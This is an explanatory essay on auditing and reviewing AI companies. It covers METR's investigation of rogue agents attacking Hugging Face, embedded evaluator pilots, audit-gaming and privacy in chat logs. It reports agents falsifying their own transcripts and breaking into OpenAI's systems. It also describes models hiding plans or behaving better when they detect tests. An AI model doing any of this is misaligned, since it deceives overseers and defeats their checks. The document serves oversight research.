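The researchers discovered the gap by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

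On the last visit, the researchers drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and identified the probable author of six more. They estimated that the new transcripts covered just over 90% of the activity on the board. Software resets had wiped parts of some transcripts, and others seemed to have been cut off early.

There is no sign that OpenAI held back transcripts to mislead anyone. It chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. That is a sensible way to find the most serious behaviour, but an auditor can learn little from it about what is missing. OpenAI chose the final set with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and the researchers could check the result.

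On 3 August the researchers asked OpenAI for broader data, but offered to finish with what they had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI initially accepted that offer, then changed its mind and provided more data. The researchers learned only on their last visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. Without the extra data, the published report would have missed this tampering.

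Time was also limited, and the transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They missed data, invented differences between datasets and often accepted the rogue agents' view of events. The Indian Express reports that Wijk called them "very credulous". METR did not notice the AI analysts lying but could not rule it out.

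### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It also commented on successive drafts, and the researchers revised them for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

The private version of the report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers could tell which words were the agents' own. A paraphrase is weaker evidence, because a reader who doubts the researchers' interpretation can't check it against the original.

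The report opens with a statement that, apart from the places marked in the text, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." This is a useful safeguard, because readers could not otherwise tell whether OpenAI had removed a password or a damaging finding. Readers still have to trust the researchers' judgement of what was important, and the researchers acknowledged a reason it might favour OpenAI. Their work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They wrote that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

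### Was the investigation independent?

One criticism of the investigation came from Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist had taken part in it. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought that examining the agents' break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure would reveal more about how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

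Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected intellectual property as a reason to limit outside access. She pointed out that makers of nuclear and aircraft systems also care about their intellectual property and still give outsiders access. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, objected that no law had required any oversight.

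Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) dismissed the investigation as "not exactly a complete study", partly because the researchers had delegated so much to AI. Greenblatt himself had jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" ("slop" is slang for careless AI output).

The investigators defended their work by saying that they had answered the questions in scope and described the work's weaknesses. They found no evidence that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts it gave them, and they took no payment, though they accepted free computing credits. They also argued that nobody could have read that much material in six days without AI help. They praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI also said it set an important precedent.

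Both sides have a good case, because they are mostly judging different things. The report is strong evidence about what the agents did on the message board during one week in July. The researchers tested whether their data were complete, and some of what they published embarrassed OpenAI. But the report can't reassure anyone about the months before that week, the break-in that followed, or OpenAI's safeguards. It would be hard to answer Shlegeris's point by writing a better report, because OpenAI decided the scope before the researchers read any transcripts.

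### Who controls an embedded evaluator's findings

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

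OpenAI also published seven principles for outside assessors. The principles give the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, provided the delay has a limit.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the private negotiations said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two AI companies at once. One person said that Anthropic's position in some of the talks appeared to have changed by 8 October.

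Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether the redactions were major.

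Anthropic's answer leaves a large exception, because its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. If Anthropic counts Faculty as new, it may approve the first reports the public sees. Anthropic said in September that it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report. Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt Claude. This doesn't show that Faculty would soften a report, and its chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. But an auditor with no apparent conflict of interest would earn that trust more easily.

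Evaluators published a letter in September setting out their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed later that month, doesn't settle the dispute. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of four measures but doesn't specify how to carry it out, so a company could claim to honour the accord with almost any kind of outside review.

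### OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and OpenAI's post.

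| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff will work inside OpenAI for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities, but only for that run and within the agreed access |
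| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In the newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the programme as a whole, although he welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. Goodfire's role looks to him like contract work for OpenAI. The research could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is unlikely to help outsiders much in checking whether the company is telling the truth.

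Access to staff is narrow too. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

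Slack messages are important for finding cases where staff used a model's analysis to justify a decision they had already made. For example, if staff cut a test short and cited a model's analysis as the reason, a transcript would show the analysis, but the messages might show that the decision came first.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from a conversation with an employee, unless OpenAI formally confirms it. This rule has a decent reason, since an employee may be mistaken or may repeat a rumour. But the rule lets OpenAI block evidence of decisions that nobody wrote down. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

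Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, raw chains of thought and many transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is better than just stating that access was adequate. The ban on results about internal-only models is more damaging. If a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack misbehaved during the pilot, Transluce could not publish the results.

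Transluce's full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee can put pressure on OpenAI's managers, but it is a weaker check than a regulator would be because it belongs to the company's own foundation.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot, which starts in early December, with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. The pilots are too new to show whether OpenAI will allow the publication of a finding that seriously embarrasses it.

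### Companies and models that behave better for auditors

Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers in West Virginia had measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found that it was dirtier than in the laboratory. An AI company can cheat an auditor similarly, by making its system detect an audit and behave better during it.

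In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a deliberately biased model that used race to predict who would reoffend. Auditors often rely on software that explains a model's decisions by feeding the model many slightly altered inputs and tracking how its outputs change. These inputs tend to look artificial, so the researchers' model could detect them and switch to a harmless rule. As a result, the software often attributed the decisions to something other than race.

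A company can do the same with its records. Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues showed, also in 2020, how an unfair decision-maker could choose a sample of its real decisions that looks fair and is hard to distinguish from a random one. The manager in the mortgage example did a cruder version of this when she handed over forty good conversations out of four thousand.

A model may also behave differently under test even if no one at the company intends it to. Apollo Research cites its joint work with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave.

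More queries don't solve this problem. If the bank recognises the auditor's account every time, 10,000 test questions will teach her no more about its treatment of customers than ten would. A few conditions help:

- The auditor tests without notice, from ordinary accounts, with questions that real customers ask. Neither the company nor the model then has an easy way to single her out.
- The company commits to its system before it knows when the audit will happen, for example by publishing a daily hash of the model and its instructions. If an engineer rewrites the chatbot's instructions the night before a test, the hash changes.
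- The auditor chooses the records. She picks entries at random after the company has published the log's root, and compares the log with a record from somewhere else, as METR did with the message board.
- She reads transcripts of ordinary use as well as tests. Neither the staff nor the model had an audit in mind when most of those transcripts were written by the software.

Direct access to the weights also helps, because the auditor can run the model on her own equipment and compare its answers with those the public receives. She may still miss a hidden behaviour that only a rare phrase triggers.

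Embedded evaluators can meet some of these conditions but not the first. OpenAI reviews and approves each of Transluce's embedded staff, so it knows who they are and when they will arrive. A serious audit would need both embedded evaluators, who can study old transcripts and internal systems that no customer sees, and anonymous testers, who can find out how the company treats people it doesn't recognise.

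### Access by legal right

A law can give an auditor access without the company's invitation. The best existing model is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can use it to study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content, and what companies do to reduce them.

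The procedure works as follows:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, show that she can protect the data and commit to publishing her results free of charge.
2. If the regulator approves her, the regulator of the country where the platform has its European base sends the platform a formal request for the data.
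3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way of meeting the request.
4. The regulator decides.

A platform can object to a request, but it doesn't choose the researcher or the question, and it doesn't make the final decision about trade secrets. Under a similar law for AI companies, METR could have asked for records of the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI might well have objected that the records would expose security weaknesses, and a regulator would have judged whether that objection was valid.

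Article 40 has limits as a model. It gives researchers data but no right to interview staff or work in a company's offices. It is also slow. The act has applied in full since February 2024, but researchers could not apply for non-public data until the detailed rules took effect in October 2025. OpenAI admitted METR's team 16 days after the attack ended, while staff still remembered it. An ordinary application to a regulator would probably have taken much longer. A law for AI incidents would need to provide faster access, like that given to officials who investigate air crashes.

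Legal rights also need enforcement, which can be slow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The separate right to public data had already applied to X for more than two years. Still, a researcher in Europe can complain to an authority that can impose fines, whereas an evaluator whom OpenAI turns away can only publicize the refusal.

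A lawsuit is another way to get records that a company doesn't want to share. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the state could demand evidence about all 80, while METR's agreement covered only one. But a court case can take years, and much of the evidence may remain confidential.

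### What would make an audit credible

The auditor should choose the questions. She and the company can reasonably agree on a starting point, but she needs the right to follow the evidence beyond the agreed dates and into other systems. If the company refuses a request, the public report should include the request and the refusal, as Transluce's report will.

The auditor also needs a way to test whether the records are complete. The company should explain how it selected them and provide a second record from another system. METR checked 100 random messages, which took an AI agent and some patient work, and exposed a gap that interviews and a first reading of the transcripts had not measured. Any audit that relies on a company's selection of records should include a similar check and publish the result in its report.

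Independent funding is harder to arrange. METR and Transluce accept no payment from OpenAI for this work, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but few auditors can afford to work for free, and METR still relied on OpenAI for computing credits. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to pay for annual audits and forbids fees that depend on the result. It would be safer for AI companies to pay into a common fund and for a regulator to appoint the auditors and pay them from it, so that no company could reward a lenient auditor with more work.

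Before the report is published, the company should have a fixed time to ask for the removal of personal data, exploitable security flaws and genuine trade secrets. The auditor should mark every redaction and state whether it affected her conclusions. Someone other than the company has to settle disputes about what counts as a trade secret. The unredacted report should go to a regulator, who can then tell whether the public version is misleading.

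Finally, an auditor should not lose her next job for writing a critical report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's admission about its drafting decisions suggests she is right, although nobody has reported that OpenAI threatened METR. Even a contract that forbids lawsuits against an evaluator can't make the company invite her back. A law that requires regular audits and lets a regulator choose the auditor would remove most of that pressure.

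Employees who contact evaluators also need protection. Under Apollo's terms, as NPR describes them, evaluators contacted by an employee who is not on the approved list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who was not on the list and knew that a manager had falsified a log would have to report it with the company's knowledge, and might reasonably keep quiet.

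## Peer review of deployed AI systems

In peer review, other specialists test whether a claim follows from its evidence, and the authors must answer their objections. An audit checks conduct against a standard, such as a law or a company's own policy. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company assessed a risk and published its report on time, even if the evidence doesn't support the report's conclusion.

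Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how the company used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had assessed the risk would have had no reason to object. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field.

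### What reviewers need

Suppose the bank with the mortgage chatbot claims that the chatbot is safe for customers. Specialists can review the claim only if the bank gives them four things:

- The safety claim, worded so that it could turn out to be false. "Fewer than one recommendation in a thousand is unsuitable" is a claim they can test, but "safe" is not.
- The test transcripts. A score shows how many answers the bank's grader passed, and reviewers need the answers themselves to judge whether the grader was right.
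- The model version, with its system prompt and tools. Otherwise the bank may have tested a different system from the one its customers use.
- A dated list of changes since release, so that reviewers know whether the test results still apply.

The last item matters more for the bank's chatbot than for an ordinary scientific paper, because the bank can change the chatbot the day after the reviewers finish, while a paper describes an experiment that is over.

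### DeepSeek-R1 in Nature

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. Nature published a peer-reviewed paper about it that September. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down language that made R1 sound human. It also added details about the model's safety and the kinds of data used to train it, though it did not publish the data. DeepSeek denied to the referees that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, as press reports had suggested, but it acknowledged that the underlying model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web.

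Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure of this, but he found it plausible because other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work suggested that DeepSeek's method didn't need such examples. Although the referees could not confirm the denial from the published material, others could use the published method to test whether it was believable.

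DeepSeek-AI (2025) discloses some weaknesses in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The company removed training texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, including about six million in mathematics alone. But the filter can't catch a paraphrased question, so R1's training data may have included versions of some older tests.

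The supplement also reports safety results with and without the filter that DeepSeek uses in its own service. The filter checks conversations for listed keywords and sends suspicious conversations to another model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. DeepSeek published that model's full instructions. The separate results are useful because a company that downloads R1 has no such filter unless it builds one.

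Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, still doubts that the text R1 writes before an answer shows how it solved the problem. He told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, that training rewarded everything R1 wrote on the way to a correct answer, including dead ends. If he is right, a published chain of thought is weaker evidence of why a system made a decision than it appears.

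### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. This was more like trying to reproduce a rival's results than like journal review, because neither company examined the arguments in the other's safety reports. They exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through the ordinary developer API, with some safety filters relaxed, but their access was uneven. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that they could not run tests that required the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2025) quoted the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in its own report.

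Anthropic tested OpenAI's models by having a version of Claude play the users in thousands of invented situations and another copy score the conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models.

Reading the transcripts changed how both companies interpreted their results, and someone who had only the original scores would have misjudged the models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because Anthropic had given them an unfamiliar format for tool calls. In one of OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

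### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The review closest to what a deployed system needs began in August 2025. Anthropic had drafted a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes, a danger it called sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what the reviewers saw:

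- the full report and the version with Anthropic's planned redactions
- a draft review by an internal Anthropic team
- unredacted samples of data from earlier safety tests
- written answers to a checklist of METR's assumptions, and to follow-up questions

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first stated that training put negligible pressure on the models' chains of thought. Under such pressure, a model can learn to hide its plans, as one did in OpenAI's 2025 experiment. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

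METR also asked to interview staff who hadn't seen the checklist answers, to compare those answers with what employees believed. It had managed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistency.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, and some of these were new. METR agreed that the risk was low but still thought a model might hide bad goals without ever writing about them.

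METR did a similar review in 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, the first of two that year. METR (2026) published separate reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report of 11 February and the revised version of 3 March. According to METR's full review of the later version, the reviewers saw five redacted passages and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with the conclusion, but found several supporting claims weak without further analysis. It was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that reviewers don't have when they must reach a verdict before release.

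The second 2026 review, in May, found the miscounted survey answer. METR has therefore gone from accepting an argument with reservations to rejecting one, which is some evidence that its reviews are not a formality.

### Reviewers who compete with the company or depend on it

A company reviewing a rival's system may exaggerate its faults, or understate them in the hope of similar treatment. Two rivals may also overlook the same faults. The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic shows little sign of exaggeration, since Anthropic praised o3 and OpenAI reported that Claude did better than OpenAI's own models at following the system prompt when users tried to override it. But OpenAI had built that test from attacks on its own models, which probably helped Claude, so the choice of tests can skew a comparison even when the reviewer is honest.

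METR doesn't sell a competing model, but it depends on companies for access. Its confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to check the 2025 review before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR understood the check as protection against leaks, not approval of its conclusions. For its 2026 report on several companies, METR gave the companies no right to approve the publication, though it cautioned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

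Journals partly remedy this by having an editor choose the referees, but the editor can still choose someone with an interest. Tunstall's employer, Hugging Face, for example, hosts R1, which was then the most popular model of its kind on the site. Publishing the reviews with the reviewers' names and interests lets readers judge such connections. A regulator could choose reviewers for AI systems, just as it could choose auditors.

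At present, often no one is required to request a review. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, could have requested an outside review but had not.

### Reviews that go out of date

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, about three weeks before it and Anthropic published their tests of older models. Anthropic had also released Opus 4.1, which was better at refusing misuse in the company's own tests. Both reports were accurate about the models they covered, but customers were already switching to newer ones.

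METR's May 2026 review was also soon out of date. The conclusion METR accepted covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. In June, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model it had evaluated on cyber tasks. A customer who read only that METR considered Anthropic's risk very low could easily miss that the review didn't cover Mythos 5.

A developer can state in advance which later models a claim covers. Anthropic's 2025 report did this, and METR checked whether Opus 4.1 fell within the stated limits. METR agreed that it did, partly because of confidential information about how the models differed. This approach avoids a full review for each small update, but someone independent has to decide whether an update is small.

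The other response is to repeat the review. METR's two reviews in March 2026 show that reviewers can return quickly when a company revises its report. Repeating a review when the company changes the system is harder, because systems change more often than reports and outsiders may not know about the changes. If the bank published a daily hash of its system, as auditors would want, the reviewers could state which hash their review covers, and readers could see when the bank published a different one. The bank could rerun the reviewed tests after each change and call the reviewers back if the results shifted or the chatbot gained a new tool.

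Some changes to deployed AI systems are reversed before anyone can review them. The update that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was live for about 16 hours. For an episode that short, a dated log of changes is more useful than a review because investigators can still examine it afterward.

### Evidence that the company chose

Reviewers mostly see what the company gives them. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although those estimates mattered to its judgement. METR also told Anthropic that its statements about finding no concerning incidents would be more convincing if the company put more effort into recording incidents and shared them with reviewers.

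A right to request transcripts would help reviewers. METR's checklist shows that a pointed question can produce evidence the company had not looked for. With it, reviewers could also pick conversations at random or ask for every test run that the company left out of its averages. As with an audit, the published review should list any request the company refused.

Like auditors, reviewers with this right would still need a second record or a published root to prove that the records were complete.

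### An unearned seal of approval

A company can advertise its system as "peer-reviewed" when the reviewers endorsed only a narrow claim, much as companies use the name of an audit in audit-washing. Nature's referees judged a paper about how DeepSeek trained R1, and did not certify every service that someone might build with it. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a critique, published in another journal, of the R1 paper's opaque data and limited safety tests. The R1 paper passed peer review with its training data unpublished, and its publication in Nature does not mean that the system is safe.

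The best protection is to publish the reviews in full, including unresolved objections. DeepSeek's exchanges with its referees were published with its paper, which is how journalists learned of its denial about OpenAI's models. Nature (2025) now publishes referees' reports and authors' replies with every research paper submitted since 16 June 2025. Anthropic released METR's 2025 review and an internal review alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic could still quote only METR's agreement in an advertisement, but anyone could look up the disagreements.

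### What published logs would add

Developers usually report their safety tests in a system card, a document that they publish when they release a model. It contains scores, selected examples and the developer's interpretation. In the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, Anthropic gives METR's testing of the model's research ability one sentence, which says the results were consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion. Complete test logs would let other specialists do several things that such a summary doesn't:

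- Regrade the answers. They could find the kind of grader error that OpenAI found in its own test, or decide that the grading rule itself was wrong.
- Recount the runs. They could see how many the developer started, how many failed for technical reasons and how many it excluded.
- Look for behaviour that nobody set out to measure. METR noticed minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more.

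If reviewers also had logs of ordinary use, they could compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves for customers. This comparison is directly relevant to METR's main disagreement about Opus 4.6, which was that the model might detect a test and behave better during it.

Test logs are also easier to publish than customers' conversations because many of the users in them are invented. Some logs would still need redactions, since Anthropic's tests got models to explain how to make weapons and drugs.

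METR could not have learned from logs how Anthropic's training affected its models' chains of thought. It found out by asking Anthropic, which had to look into its own training before it could answer. Reviewers therefore need the right to question the developer even if every transcript is public.

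## Privacy, trade secrets and security

Publishing the full transcript of a customer's conversation with a bank's mortgage chatbot would let anyone check the bank's advice. It would also reveal the customer's income and debts, show rival banks how the chatbot works, and perhaps expose a password that the software used during the conversation. These risks are greatest with public release, because the law can require a regulator or an auditor to keep the transcript confidential but can't require that of everyone on the internet.

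### Why removing names isn't enough

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that some 650,000 of its users had made over three months. AOL meant the data for academic researchers and had replaced each username with a number. But all of one person's searches carried the same number, so anyone could read, for example, everything that user 4417749 had looked up in that time.

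Within days, two New York Times reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, identified her as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. She confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL had taken the file down by then, but other people had already copied it.

The searches were also misleading. "Hand tremors" and "bipolar" would have led a stranger to conclude that Arnold was ill, but she said she had looked them up to reassure worried friends.

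AOL could have given every search its own number, but then researchers couldn't have studied how people refine a search. AI transcripts have the same problem, because an investigator needs to read a user's statements together to judge whether the chatbot gave bad advice, and the combined statements can identify the user.

People also put a great deal of personal information into chatbots. *Trust No Bot* (Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2024) examined WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Identifying details appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Someone who pastes in a letter for translation may include the name and address of the sender, who hasn't agreed to share them. Other conversations contained no names but described drug use or sexual preferences in detail, which a filter for names and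 phone numbers would miss.

AI has made it cheaper to do what the two reporters did. Robin Staab and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could guess details such as location and income from people's Reddit comments, with up to 85% accuracy. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews its AI interviewer had conducted with 1,250 professionals. Tianshi Li, a privacy researcher, gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to widely available models with web search, and linked six of them to specific papers and so to their authors. Kémy Adé's immigration file would probably be easier to identify than most, because few French researchers at McMaster University study the immunology of ageing.

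### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times, which exposed AOL's mistake, sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT. A federal court in New York has since combined the case with others brought by news organisations and authors. The newspapers want ChatGPT's logs to find out how often the chatbot repeats their work to users.

*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the newspapers first asked for 120 million conversations and settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business customers. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce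 all 20 million.

OpenAI objected that it knew of no court that had ordered a company to hand over personal information on this scale. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), it pointed out that people who sue Google don't get to read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, an article critical of the order, objected that nobody had asked or notified the users, and doubted that anonymising the chats would keep them private.

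District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Lee, the court accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the lawyers could do with the rest. The court also held that conversations without newspaper text were relevant, because they could help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the originals. Stein distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls, since users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

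That last argument is weak, because people who voluntarily give a company information, as Gmail users do with their emails, haven't agreed to let the company's opponents read it. The safeguards are a better justification. There was also a good reason not to let OpenAI pick the conversations, since METR found during the Hugging Face investigation that outsiders can learn little from a company's selection about what it left out.

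OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, after AI software had made more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation, according to the newspapers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). At a hearing in January, Wang called the volume "frankly mindboggling," according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). She told OpenAI to redo the work with fewer redactions, and it delivered a new version a week later. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

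The newspapers asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and kept deleting after Wang ordered it to stop in May 2025. They also allege that it replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and that it told the court it couldn't search its logs when it could. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

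OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement (quoted in Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*). In August it told the court that it had neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). OpenAI also described the disputed conduct as routine in heavily litigated cases (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the testimony that the newspapers' motion relies on most is blacked out in the public copy.

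Part of the dispute is a conflict between protecting users' privacy and preserving evidence. The newspapers wanted OpenAI to keep the missing conversations, including some that users wanted gone and had deleted or held in ChatGPT's temporary mode.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reviewed the case on 2 November, when the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI's copying was lawful. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a running list of developments, listed no ruling on the sanctions request in late November. OpenAI would have little reason to list a ruling against itself, but there doesn't seem to have been one.

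The conversations went to lawyers and their experts, not to the public, and OpenAI describes tight controls on copying and printing. Those recipients would break a court order by identifying a user, so redaction that is good enough for them may be far too weak for a file that anyone can download. The first version of the sample also shows that a company can remove so much that the records are no longer useful as evidence.

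People outside a company may read its logs even if the logs never reach a court. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI lets "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The court has not yet tested the claim.

### Protecting a statistic with noise

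Outsiders sometimes need only a count, such as how many customers a bank's chatbot steered to an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank can publish that without releasing the conversations. But even a count can reveal information about one person. If it rises from 500 to 501 on the day a woman complains, a neighbour who knows about her complaint learns something about her mortgage.

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this. It limits how much any one person's data can change the chance of any published result:

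chance of a result with her data ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without her data

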